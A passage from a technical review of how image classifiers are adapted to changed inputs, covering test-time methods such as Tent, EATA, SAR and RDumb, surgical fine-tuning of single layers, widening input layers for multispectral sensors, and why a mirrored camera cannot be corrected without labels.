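Tent reached an average accuracy of 56.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 50.1% for new normalisation statistics alone. Measured against the frozen ResNet-50 of Schneider and colleagues, it recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. It also helped a model trained on photographs of house numbers to read handwritten digits, lowering its error rate from 18.2% to 10.0%. But when a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

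But a high initial error rate doesn't always prevent recovery. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a frozen ResNet-50 was right on 2.2% of the pictures with the most severe Gaussian noise. New statistics raised this to 15.5%, and Tent raised it to 28.4%, although most of the answers it started from were wrong. Perhaps the errors were scattered over many classes, so they pulled the parameters in different directions instead of adding up as consistent errors would have.

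### Why the same updates can collapse

Tent minimizes the entropy of a model's predictions, whether or not they are correct. If a model assigns every picture to the same class with complete confidence, its predictions have zero entropy, the lowest possible value.

Wang and colleagues point out that optimising a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the class that is already most likely. Tent makes this solution harder to reach by averaging its objective over a batch of pictures that share the same parameters, but a large enough offset can still favour one class for every picture.

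The cat-and-dog model shows how this can happen. If β is 2 instead of 0.5, the scores are 3 and 1, so the model classifies both pictures as cats. The same calculation now raises β to 2.17 and lowers γ to 0.97. The offset β pushes the score towards "cat" for every picture, while the gain γ controls how much the picture affects the score. Further updates do the same, so the model becomes more confident that both pictures are cats and relies less on what they show.

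Tent can also fail when contrast is reversed. Suppose β = 0 and a new encoding turns a signal of 1 into −1 and −1 into 1. Changing γ from 1 to −1 would repair the model exactly, which new statistics could not do. But entropy falls as scores move away from zero, so Tent raises γ above 1 and makes the wrong answers more confident. In a deep network, signals with the wrong sign might make later layers less certain, which would give Tent an error signal it could use. However, the character network of Eastwood and colleagues was highly confident in its wrong answers under inversion, and its repair relied on histograms saved from source data.

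### MEMO and its resets

*MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) can adapt a model to a single picture. It makes altered copies of the picture, averages the model's predicted probabilities over them, and updates the model once to lower the entropy of that average. The updated model then classifies the original picture. MEMO changes all the parameters, but it starts again from the trained model for each picture.

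The entropy of the averaged prediction is low only when the model's predictions for the copies are confident and agree with each other. Suppose the model classifies one copy as a cat with 99% confidence and another as a dog with 99% confidence. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.056, so the average of the two entropies would be low despite the disagreement. But the averaged prediction is 50% cat and 50% dog, and its entropy is 0.693, the highest possible for two classes. MEMO improved accuracy by 1 to 8 percentage points across several models and image datasets.

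A model that always gives the same answer will give that answer for every copy, so MEMO's objective does not rule out collapse either. The resets protect against it. Lee and colleagues tested MEMO without the resets, and also restricted the updates to certain layers. The table shows average accuracy over 14 corruptions from ImageNet-C, where the frozen model scored 46.5%.

| Parameters updated | Reset after every picture | Never reset |
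|---|---|---|
| All | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| First block of layers | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Without resets, updating the whole model made it collapse, while updating only the first block gave the best result in the table. Lee and colleagues found that the damage grew with the number of test pictures, and they attribute it to distortion of the features learned in training. Updating only the first block can correct a mismatch at the input without changing what the later layers learned.

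On CIFAR-10-C, which has smaller pictures and ten classes, updating the whole model without resets was less harmful. Accuracy reached 69.7%, compared with 67.8% for the frozen model and 75.5% when only the first two layers were updated. On ImageNet-C, the first layer alone was not enough. The best choice of layers therefore differed between the two datasets, and someone without labels would have to guess which to update.

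### EATA: filtering pictures and limiting drift

Resets prevent errors from accumulating, but they also discard useful changes. Niu and colleagues' comparison on the most severe version of ImageNet-C shows how much this reduces performance. The figures are averages over the 15 corruptions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen ResNet-50 | 18.0% |
| MEMO | 23.9% |
| Tent, reset after every batch | 30.6% |
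| New normalisation statistics only | 33.5% |
| Tent, reset before each new corruption | 42.6% |
| EATA, reset before each new corruption | 47.8% |
| EATA, never reset | 48.0% |

Resetting Tent after every batch made it perform worse than using new normalization statistics alone. Most of its benefit came from many small updates in a consistent direction.

Niu and colleagues' method, EATA, keeps the updates but adds three safeguards. One ignores pictures whose predictions have an entropy above 0.4 × ln 1,000 ≈ 2.76, and gives the most weight to the most confident of the rest. This makes the updates more reliable, because a very uncertain prediction is a poor guide to which way the parameters should move. On severe Gaussian noise, the filter raised accuracy from Tent's 28.4% to 34.3%.

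Another safeguard skips pictures whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones. It is mainly meant to save computation, since similar predictions lead to similar updates. Together, the two filters cut the number of pictures used for updates from 50,000 to 19,121, and the second one raised accuracy by less than a point. The second filter might also slow a drift towards one class, because as more pictures are assigned to that class, their predictions start to resemble the average and they are skipped.

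Forgetting is a separate problem. A model that adapts to noisy pictures may get worse at the clean ones it was trained on. EATA therefore adds a penalty to the entropy,

penalty = λ Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ°)²,

where θᵢ° is a parameter's original value, θᵢ is its current value and λ sets the overall strength. The importance ωᵢ is high if a small change to that parameter would strongly affect the model's fit to its own original answers on clean pictures. If two parameters both move by 0.1, one with an importance of 50 adds 0.5 to the sum and one with an importance of 1 adds only 0.01. Niu and colleagues calculated the importances from 2,000 unlabelled clean pictures and found that 500 were enough. After an encoding change, someone would need to have kept pictures in the old encoding.

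When the corruptions arrived one after another without resetting the model, Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted pictures fell rapidly towards zero after the first three corruptions. EATA's accuracy on clean pictures stayed close to the original. With all 15 corruptions mixed together at the highest severity, Tent lowered accuracy from 18.0% to 2.3%, while EATA raised it to 26.6%.

### SAR: finding parameters that tolerate bad updates

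In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed a collapse as it happened while running entropy minimisation on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. The model adapted normally to moderate Gaussian noise, but under severe noise it came to assign every picture to the same class. As the collapse began, the gradient (the vector of slopes that determines each update) suddenly became very large and then shrank almost to zero.

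The researchers concluded that a few pictures with large gradients had made the model collapse. A threshold on gradient size would be difficult to set, because the normal size varies between models and corruptions. Entropy always lies between 0 and the logarithm of the number of classes, which makes a threshold easier to set, so their method, SAR, filters by entropy instead, as EATA does. The filter removes some of the pictures with large gradients but misses those on which the model is confident.

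To limit the harm from the rest, SAR looks for a *flat minimum*, a region where small changes to the parameters barely affect the entropy. It minimises the worst entropy within a distance ρ of the current parameters θ:

minimise over θ: max H(θ + ε), for all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Suppose two parameter settings both give an entropy of 0.5, but a small disturbance can raise it to 0.6 in the first and to 2.0 in the second. SAR scores the settings by these higher values, so it favours the first, where one bad update would do less damage. In practice, it moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters.

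Flatness alone does not prevent collapse, because a model that gives every input the same answer can also lie in a flat region, as its vanishing gradient suggests. The updates are meant to lower entropy, but very low entropy is also a sign that they have failed. SAR therefore keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the original parameters if the average falls below a small threshold. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with terms that also keep the model's internal features from collapsing.

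### Why simple resets worked on long streams

The usual test for continual adaptation joins the most severe versions of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions into one stream of 750,000 pictures. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that this was too short to reveal every failure, and built streams of 7.5 million. Each picture has two corruptions, and from one picture to the next, one gradually fades as the other grows stronger. They adjusted the severities so that a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy would stay at about 34%, 17% or 2% throughout a stream. A drop in an adapting model's accuracy therefore cannot simply mean that the pictures have become harder.

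RDumb is a deliberately simple method used as a comparison for existing ones. It uses EATA's two filters but not its drift penalty, and it restores the model's original parameters every 1,000 batches of 64 pictures.

| Method | Short stream | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen ResNet-50 | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
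| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| EATA without the drift penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Without its drift penalty, EATA looked stable on the short stream but failed on the medium and hard long streams. The penalty, which Niu and colleagues had added to prevent forgetting, therefore also held off collapse. RDumb beat the full EATA by only 1 to 5 points. Its results don't show that resets alone would keep Tent from collapsing, because RDumb also filters its pictures.

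Press and colleagues call any fall below the frozen model's accuracy a collapse, whether or not the model predicts the same class for every image. EATA was the only earlier parameter-updating method that did not collapse with ResNet-50, but it did with a vision transformer, scoring 38.5% on the medium streams compared with 42.0% for the frozen model and 50.2% for RDumb. Despite its resets, RDumb also collapsed with a Swin transformer on the hard streams, scoring 8.0% compared with 9.3% for the frozen model.

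Resets work because the model adapts faster than it declines. On corruptions set aside for choosing settings, the filtered updates reached their best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches. A model that resets every 1,000 batches therefore spends most of its time near its best accuracy. Reset intervals from 500 to 2,000 batches gave almost the same accuracy, 46.0% to 46.7%, although measuring this required labels. For some uses, 12,500 images would take a long time to collect, about two months at the rate of the Scottish breast screening service.

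*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after every reset and that one fixed reset interval is unlikely to suit every case. SAR's entropy threshold avoids a fixed interval, but it triggers a reset only after the model has become unusually confident.

Press and colleagues also studied collapse mathematically, in a model with one normalisation layer and one linear layer trained with Tent's objective. Accuracy rose at first, then either stayed high or collapsed, depending on the noise in the data, so an early rise does not guarantee later stability. The weights kept growing during adaptation, as they did in a real network. But they grew steeply only after accuracy had fallen, so the steep growth could not serve as an early warning.

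### Which changes these methods help with in CLIP

Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 adaptation methods on the same version of CLIP. They used three main kinds of test images: corrupted photographs, "natural shifts" such as sketches and newly collected pictures of ImageNet's classes, and specialised collections such as aircraft, flowers and food. The table gives average accuracy for some of the methods.

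| Method | What it adjusts | Corruptions | Natural shifts | Specialised collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | nothing | 25.5% | 57.2% | 63.8% |
| Tent | normalisation layers | 26.9% | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| SAR | normalisation layers | 31.6% | 57.5% | 63.9% |
| DeYO | normalisation layers | 35.0% | 57.9% | 64.3% |
| TPS | embeddings of the class descriptions | 27.4% | 63.0% | 65.2% |
| OnZeta | estimates of how common each class is | 29.4% | 59.9% | 69.4% |

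DeYO, which also uses evidence from small patches of the picture, raised accuracy on corrupted images by 9.5 points. None of the three methods that update normalisation layers gained as much as one point on the other two kinds of test. Huang and colleagues explain that noise and blur disturb the low-level signals that these layers rescale. An unfamiliar type of aircraft does not mainly change those signals, so rescaling them helps little.

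This favours normalisation updates for encoding changes, many of which resemble the corruptions. But CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures is 66.7%, so even DeYO recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy lost to the corruptions. Minimising entropy is not enough by itself, since Tent gained only 1.4 points. The choice of pictures to learn from made a larger difference.

Altered copies can help without any change to the model. ZERO discards the copies the model is uncertain about and takes a vote among its predictions on the rest. On natural shifts it scored 60.9%, compared with 59.9% for TPT, which makes a MEMO-like update to the wording of the class descriptions. But on corruptions ZERO scored only 23.0%, worse than unadapted CLIP. Every copy of a noisy picture starts from the same noise, so a vote may repeat the error. The survey by Niu and colleagues calls methods like ZERO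 *test-time scaling*, because they use more computation per prediction without lasting changes to the model.

CLIP's extensive training doesn't prevent collapse either. TPT, a method for adapting CLIP, normally resets its updates after each picture. When Huang and colleagues removed the resets, TPT performed well on the first 500 pictures, fell below 10% accuracy within four groups of 500, and ended near 3%. They conclude that early mistakes had affected the parameters and that later updates reinforced those mistakes.

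### Ramen: learning from similar pictures

If a hospital sends images from two scanners to one model, updates made for one scanner's images may not suit the other's. *Ramen* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses such mixtures by giving each image its own temporary version of CLIP, adapted to similar images from earlier in the stream.

1. CLIP classifies the new picture. Ramen files the picture's embedding under the predicted class, together with the gradient of its entropy with respect to the normalisation parameters.
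2. From every class, it selects the same number of stored pictures, choosing those most similar to the new one.
3. It combines their saved gradients into one update, giving more weight to confident and similar pictures.
4. The updated CLIP gives its final answer, and Ramen restores the original parameters.

Images with similar embeddings often have a similar kind of corruption, so the selection tends to separate the two scanners' images without scanner labels. Drawing equally from all classes counters the model's drift towards one answer. Ramen saves the gradients, so it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new image.

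Bao and colleagues also derive what one small entropy-lowering step does to the features. They consider two classes and a single normalisation layer with *d* features, each with a gain that starts at 1. If the features are uncorrelated, the share of feature *h* in the total gain becomes

r_h = (1 + ηa_h) / (d + ηΣa_l), where a_h = D_h × M_h.

D_h is the squared difference between the two class descriptions on that feature. M_h is the average of the feature's squared value over the pictures, with more weight on pictures the model is uncertain about. The step therefore strengthens features that differ between the descriptions and have large values in the pictures.

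Suppose there are two features and η = 1. A class feature such as fur has *a* = 0.2, and the fog feature has *a* = 0.25 because fog varies widely in a mixed batch. The class feature's share falls from 50% to 1.2/2.45 = 49%, so the model relies slightly more on the fog. If Ramen selects pictures with similar amounts of fog and this lowers the fog feature's *a* to 0.02, the class feature's share instead rises to 1.2/2.22 = 54%.

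The argument holds only if feature values average close to zero, because M_h uses squared values rather than deviations from the mean. M_h could be large even if every selected picture had the same strong fog signal. The theorem also covers only one step, and while it shows which features gain influence, it does not guarantee better accuracy or rule out collapse after many steps. Ramen's resets keep errors from accumulating in the parameters. But its memory sorts pictures by CLIP's predicted labels, so a selection that looks balanced may not contain equal numbers of cats and dogs.

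## Retraining with a few labelled images: which layers to change

With labelled images, training can correct a wrong prediction instead of reinforcing it. But labels in a new encoding are often scarce. A hospital might have 100 images with confirmed diagnoses from its new scanner, while a vision transformer can have tens of millions of parameters. Many different settings of those parameters would fit the 100 images, and some would fail on new images. *Surgical fine-tuning* reduces this risk by retraining one part of the network and freezing the rest.

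### Tuning one block at a time

Lee and colleagues tested surgical fine-tuning on three kinds of change. An input-level change alters the pictures, for example by adding noise. In a feature-level change, the classes keep their names but contain different things. A vegetable class, for example, might contain different kinds of vegetable. An output-level change alters how features relate to answers. For example, CIFAR-Flip keeps the same pictures but reverses the numbering of the ten classes, so that class 0 becomes class 9.

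For each test, the researchers trained a convolutional network on source images and divided it into three or four blocks and a last layer. They then fine-tuned each part separately on labelled target images, usually 400 to 5,000.

| Test | Kind of change | All parameters tuned | Best single part tuned | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | input | 79.9% | 82.8% | first block |
| ImageNet-C | input | 50.7% | 51.6% | first block |
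| Living-17 (animals) | feature | 92.8% | 93.2% | a middle block |
| Entity-30 (objects) | feature | 79.3% | 81.2% | a middle block |
| CIFAR-Flip | output | 85.9% | 93.8% | last layer |
| Waterbirds | output | 88.0% | 89.9% | last layer |
| CelebA (hair colour) | output | 82.2% | 86.2% | last layer |

The frozen model scored 52.6% on CIFAR-10-C. Both methods improved on this a great deal, and tuning only the first block beat full fine-tuning by almost three points. Tuning the first block also worked well with a single labelled image per class. Its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of labels grew, and Lee and colleagues expect tuning more layers to work better when labels are plentiful.

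On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, five labelled pictures per class raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.2% to 51.6%. EATA, which adapts without labels, came close, reaching 48.0% on the same corruptions from almost the same starting accuracy. However, it had up to 50,000 unlabelled pictures of each corruption.

### Hospital slides and satellite images

Lee and colleagues also tested CLIP on two real-world changes. It had to recognise tumours in pathology slides from a new hospital, with 100 labelled images for training, and identify 62 types of building or land use in satellite images of Africa, with one labelled image per type.

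| Parameters tuned | Pathology slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Patch embedding | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Tuning the patch embedding gave the best result on the slides but almost no improvement on the satellite images, where tuning the last three blocks worked best. Tuning fewer parameters therefore doesn't seem to help simply by limiting overfitting, since the same choice should then have done well on both tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of change in the images. Lighting differs between hospitals, which mostly affects the input, while buildings in different regions differ in shape and spacing, which later layers represent.

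The contrast could also help with diagnosis. If tuning the input layer helps far more than tuning later ones, the encoding is a likely cause of the problem. But measuring the difference requires labels, including some that the model doesn't train on. For the slides, the researchers used 100 labelled images for training and another 100 to choose settings such as the learning rate, so they needed 200 labels in total.

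The result on the slides also depended on how the model was first trained, which affected accuracy more than any of the later tuning did. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with AdamW, an optimisation procedure that often suits transformers better than the one used for the results in the table. The model then scored 96.2% without any tuning, 96.4% when all layers were tuned, and 96.9% when only the patch embedding was tuned.

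On the satellite images, full fine-tuning with AdamW lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 29.2%, while tuning only the last three blocks raised it to 46.1%. A larger version of CLIP was less fragile. Full fine-tuning gave 52.9% and tuning only the last three blocks gave 52.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Why changing the first layer can be enough

In the two-layer network discussed at the start, replacing the first-layer weights B with BA⁻¹ cancels an invertible change A, because (BA⁻¹)(Ax) = Bx.

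Sometimes retraining the last layer also works. If a scanner halves every value and the first layer has no bias, that layer's outputs are also halved, and doubling the last layer's weights restores the answer. But retraining the last layer can't help if the new encoding makes all of the first layer's sums negative, because the network sets negative sums to zero. Lee and colleagues' proof uses such a case, a change that reverses the sign of every input.

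When the correct answers change instead of the inputs, it can be better to tune the last layer. If every correct output changes sign, reversing the sign of the last layer's weights fixes the model exactly. Tuning only the first layer may be useless. Its outputs can't be negative, so if the last layer's weights are all positive, the final output can't be negative either.

To test this reasoning in a deeper network, Lee and colleagues added noise to the parameters of one block of a trained network. When the noise was in the first block, retraining only that block gave 92.5% accuracy, retraining the whole network gave 87.8%, and retraining only the last layer gave 33.7%. When the noise was in a later block or the last layer, retraining only the noisy part was slightly better than retraining the whole network. This is clearer evidence than the photographs provide, because the researchers knew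 where the mismatch was. However, noisy parameters are only a stand-in for a new encoding.

### How full fine-tuning can damage what the model knows

Full fine-tuning can also reach the repair BA⁻¹, since it can change the first layer. But other solutions can fit a small set of examples as well.

A simple example is a model that multiplies three input features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, by weights b₁, b₂ and b₃, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by a last-layer weight *v*. In training, x₃ was always zero. The model learned a value of 1 for *v*, b₁ and b₂, and b₃ happens to be 0. In the new images, x₃ can be nonzero, and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃. The only labelled new image has x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, so its correct answer is 2.

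If only the first layer can change, training raises b₃ to 2, and the model then gives the right answer for every picture. If both layers can change, gradient descent with very small steps divides the correction between them and ends at v ≈ 1.60 and b₃ ≈ 1.25. Their product is 2, so the model gets the labelled example right. But *v* also multiplies the two old features, so a picture with x₁ = 1 and nothing else now gets 1.60 instead of 1. The labelled example doesn't show this mistake, but labelled examples of both old features would have prevented it. This is one reason more labels reduce the advantage of surgical fine-tuning.

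Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen under the following assumptions.

1. The network is linear, with one signal between its two layers.
2. The old images occupy only some of the possible input directions.
3. Half of the target images come from the old distribution, and the other half lie entirely in new directions.
4. One rule gives the correct answers for old and new images alike.
5. There are enough labelled examples to cover the new directions, but fewer examples than old directions.

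First-layer tuning then reaches zero error with high probability, and full fine-tuning never does. For one new direction and a 95% guarantee, the proof requires at least 37 labelled examples and a larger number of old directions. It doesn't establish the size of the error from full fine-tuning, so it can't be used to predict the three points on CIFAR-10-C.

### Mirroring, a moved camera and lost detail

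Few encoding changes satisfy these assumptions. A new scanner usually affects every image, not half of them. The assumption of one rule also fails for mirroring, because a mirrored left-turn sign can have the same pixels as an ordinary right-turn sign. The simpler argument with BA⁻¹ still applies to mirroring, which only rearranges pixels and can be reversed by a matrix.

Whether the first layer can make that repair depends on the network's design. In a convolutional network, mirroring the first layer's filters restores the right responses but leaves them in mirrored positions, so the filters in later layers would have to be mirrored too. In a vision transformer, rearranging the patch embedding's weights and the position codes can correct for the change completely, without altering later layers.

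When the camera moves, no single matrix A works for all scenes, because nearer objects shift further in the picture. Neither the exact repair nor the theorem covers this case, but retraining might still produce an approximate correction.

For a lossy change, A has no inverse, but some filters may still work. Suppose the new software replaces each of two neighbouring pixels with their average. The two-pixel detector from the beginning, which gives both pixels a weight of 0.5, still produces the same output, but an edge filter that subtracts one pixel from the other now always produces zero. The pairs 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, 0.2 both become 0.5, 0.5, so new first-layer weights cannot separate them, and retraining can only teach the model to rely on other evidence.

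### Rewriting the input layer without any training

Someone who knows exactly how the encoding changed can calculate the new weights without labelled images. Kiya, Iijima and colleagues (2022) used this approach to protect privacy in *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer*. A client scrambles pictures with a secret key before sending them to an outside service, which runs a model rewritten with the same key.

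The scrambling cuts each picture into 196 patches and shuffles them. It also shuffles the 768 values within each patch, using the same order for every patch, and reverses half of them by replacing each value *v* with 1 − *v*. The model then rescales values to run from −1 to 1, which turns the reversal into a change of sign. Kiya and colleagues cancel each operation by changing the model's parameters. They reorder the position codes to match the patches, reorder the rows of the patch embedding to match the values, and change the sign of the rows whose values were reversed.

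A patch with two values shows how the last two steps work. Suppose the rescaled values are 0.4 and −0.6, with weights 3 and 5, so the sum is 1.2 − 3.0 = −1.8. Swapping the values and reversing the sign of the first gives 0.6 and 0.4. Doing the same to the weights gives −5 and 3, and the sum is

0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 3 = −1.8.

On CIFAR-10, the rewritten model classified 99.03% of scrambled pictures correctly, the same accuracy the original model had on ordinary pictures. *Block-Wise Encryption for Reliable Vision Transformer models* (2023) extends the idea to multiplying the patch embedding by any random invertible matrix.

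Ordinary fine-tuning may not find such a repair even though it exists. In *Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer Using Images Encrypted with Restricted Random Permutation Matrices* (2024), a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on fully scrambled pictures was less accurate than one fine-tuned on plain pictures, though milder scrambling lowered accuracy less. *Efficient Fine-Tuning with Domain Adaptation for Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer* (2024) therefore uses the known scrambling to rewrite the embeddings before fine-tuning.

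### Choosing layers automatically

Trying every block takes one training run per block and a set of labelled images for comparing the results. Lee and colleagues tried using gradients instead. Their better method, Auto-RGN, divides the size of each layer's gradient by the size of its parameters. A layer with a gradient of size 2 and parameters of size 10 gets 0.2, and a layer with a gradient of size 3 and parameters of size 60 gets 0.05. The first layer would have the higher learning rate, since its parameters need a larger change relative to their size.

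Auto-RGN needs a single training run and did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all seven tests. It was usually less accurate than tuning only the best block, scoring 81.4% compared with 82.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 87.7% compared with 93.8% on CIFAR-Flip. Another method, which froze the layers whose gradients varied most between images, was only 17.3% accurate on CIFAR-Flip.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, retracts an earlier claim that gradients on misclassified pictures reveal which layers to retrain. He divided a ResNet-18 into seven groups of layers and retrained all 35 combinations of three groups. The combination with the largest gradients came 11th, and a random choice would do at least that well 31% of the time. Combinations that included the top-ranked group did better on average than the rest, and low rankings reliably predicted the most harmful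 choices. Pasichnyk was correcting ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10, and his ranking differs from Auto-RGN, so his findings don't refute the results on corrupted pictures. They suggest using gradients to rule out bad choices, then comparing the remaining ones on labelled images.

### Fitting a new input layer for another sensor

Sometimes the new images have a different number of channels, so the old first layer cannot process them. A model trained on colour photographs takes three numbers per pixel, while a Sentinel-2 image has 13 bands. The simplest solution is to keep only the three bands closest to red, green and blue.

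Another option is to widen the first layer, which requires choosing its new weights. *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?* (2026) describes averaging the three colour weights and copying the average to every new channel. *GeoCrossBench* (2025) does the same but divides each copy by the number of channels, so that their total doesn't grow as bands are added. Averaging preserves filters that respond to brightness but can erase those that compare colours. For example, weights of 0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 0 for blue average to zero, so the widened filter responds to nothing until training changes it.

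*Beyond the Visible* (2025) keeps the weights for the colour channels and starts those for the additional channels at zero, so the model initially gives the same outputs as before. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Geospatial Foundation Models through Embedding Deflection* (2025) leaves the original patch embedding unchanged and adds a separate one for the extra bands.

Training a new patch embedding from scratch is riskier. *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026) adapts the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for outlining objects, to find avalanches in radar images. A new patch embedding for six channels of radar and terrain data reached at most 57.17% intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover. The researchers then pretrained the new layer on images without avalanche labels, teaching it either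 to fill in hidden parts of the images or to reproduce the original model's embeddings. Even the best version did worse than using three channels with the old layer, so they dropped the idea.

In *SPECTRA*, Li, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of preparing the input. They use three models pretrained on satellite images and four mapping tasks: floods, burn scars, landslides and crops. The table gives the intersection over union, averaged over classes and then over 60 combinations of model, task and fine-tuning method.

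| What the old patch embedding receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The best-matching bands | 66.4% |
| All bands, converted by a new network with random starting weights | 64.1% |
| The best-matching bands plus a learned correction from all bands | 69.2% |

The learned correction starts at zero, so training begins with an input that the old layers can already use. The random network also receives every band, but its initial outputs differ from the values the old layers were trained on, so the model has to adapt to these new values while it learns the task.

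The gains were largest where selecting bands had discarded the most. For a model limited to red, green and blue, Li and colleagues' complete method scored 85.5% on the flood task, compared with 75.4% for full fine-tuning on the selected bands. Where a model's six bands already matched the burn-scar images, full fine-tuning still scored higher, at 87.7% compared with 85.4%.

The complete method also uses LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix and learns a small correction made from two thin matrices. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 16 has 32,000 parameters instead of a million. The method trained only 3% to 8% of its parameters, but it still needed training images with every pixel labelled, which are expensive to produce.

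Surgical fine-tuning, which retrained one stage of the encoder chosen by Auto-RGN, averaged 65.4% on the selected bands, below full fine-tuning's 67.8%. These models were learning a new task as well as a new input, so retraining one stage was less likely to be enough. For the same reason, the gain from extra bands reflects the useful information they add, not the recovery of accuracy lost to an encoding change.

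Some researchers leave the input layer alone and turn the new data into ordinary pictures. In *Lightweight Adaptation of General-Purpose VLMs for Multispectral and SAR Image Understanding*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) convert multispectral and radar measurements this way and train a small LoRA correction. This improved all four vision-language models they tested. *Zero-Shot Multi-Spectral Learning* (2025) reports gains for Google's Gemini 2.5 from such pictures without retraining. The conversion has to fit the data into three colour channels, so it can lose detail that a wider input layer would keep.

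### Losing the old encoding

A model repaired for new images may stop working on old ones. Adjusting the two-pixel detector to the new value range changed both weights to 0.25 and the bias to 0. An old picture with pixels of 0.1 and 0.2 should score −0.35, but the repaired detector gives it +0.075. It classifies every old picture as positive unless both pixels are completely black.

The same thing happened to Kiya and colleagues' rewritten transformer. It classified only 9.06% of unscrambled pictures correctly, about the same as guessing among ten classes. They wanted this result because it makes a stolen model useless without the key, but it would be a problem for a hospital that still has one old scanner or wants to re-examine stored images.

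Freezing the later layers doesn't stop a model from forgetting how to classify source images, because the retrained first layer no longer processes them correctly. Lee and colleagues measured how well their fine-tuned models did on target images, but not how much accuracy the models lost on source images.

If retraining changed only the input layer, the hospital can store both versions of that layer and use the one that matches each image. In a vision transformer with 768 values per patch and 768 numbers per embedding, the second copy adds only about 590,000 weights. The hospital can switch LoRA corrections on and off in the same way, because the original weights remain frozen. Both methods require a reliable record of each image's encoding, such as the software version in a mammogram's header. Without that record, the model has to handle both encodings with the same parameters, so its training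 set should contain labelled images of each.

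## Mirrored, rotated and shuffled images: what unlabelled pictures leave undecided

Some encoding changes cannot be corrected without labels or other outside information, because no number of unlabelled images is enough to distinguish the new encoding from the old.

### A camera that sees left and right arrows

Suppose a camera in a warehouse photographs boxes on a belt. Each box has an arrow that shows which way a sorting machine should send it. Half of the arrows point left and half point right, and a trained model reads them perfectly. Then a technician refits the camera, which now mirrors every picture. Left arrows appear to point right and right arrows appear to point left, so the frozen model misreads every arrow and its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

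As a collection, the pictures look the same as before, because half still show a left arrow and half a right one. A two-sample test has no difference to detect. The normalisation statistics are still correct and the model is as confident as before, so neither recomputing the statistics nor minimising entropy would restore the right answers.

Now compare two worlds. In world A nobody touched the camera, and in world B it mirrors every picture. A correction method that sees only unlabelled pictures and the old model receives the same material in both worlds, so it produces the same new model in both. Whatever that model answers for a given picture is right in one world and wrong in the other. Therefore

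accuracy in A + accuracy in B = 100%.

Keeping the old model gives 100% accuracy in world A and 0% in world B. Swapping all its answers gives the reverse, and guessing gives 50% in each. No method, even a randomized one, can do better than 50% in both worlds, because it would choose each answer with the same probability in A and B.

The argument has four premises.

1. Every picture is as common as its mirror image. This applies to the whole picture, so a printed word on the wall behind the belt would break it.
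2. The correct answer depends on direction. A model that only had to find the arrow, or tell boxes from barrels, could ignore the mirroring.
3. The method receives no other information about the new encoding. It may use labelled pictures from before the change, since these are the same in both worlds, but not a note from the technician.
4. Both worlds are possible.

The argument rules out a guarantee, but one possibility may still be more likely than the others. If only one refit in a hundred mirrors the picture, keeping the old model is the right choice 99% of the time.

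The first premise fails if 70% of the arrows point left. After mirroring, about 70 of every 100 arrows appear to point right. Without mirroring, the chance of seeing fewer than 50 left arrows in 100 pictures is below 1 in 10,000, so a majority of right arrows suggests that the camera is mirrored. But this assumes that the mix of boxes hasn't changed. If the warehouse now sends 70% of its boxes to the right, an unmirrored camera produces the same pictures, and flipping them would make a perfect model wrong every time.

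### What one label settles

A single correct label is enough to tell whether the camera is mirroring the picture. If somebody looks at a box and records that its arrow points left, the camera is mirroring the picture only if it shows the arrow pointing right. If 5% of labels are wrong, relying on one label gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and taking the majority of three does so about 0.7% of the time.

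It also assumes that a mirror flip is the only alternative. Suppose the arrows can point in four directions, and the new camera may turn the picture by any number of quarter turns, with or without mirroring it. There are then eight possible encodings. If one label shows that an apparent right arrow really points up, two encodings remain possible, a quarter turn clockwise and a flip across the diagonal that swaps up and right. A second label decides between them if its arrow really points left or right, but not if it points down, because both encodings turn down into left.

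The missing information can also come from the technician's note, or from a robot following the arrow and reaching the wrong door.

### The impossibility theorems

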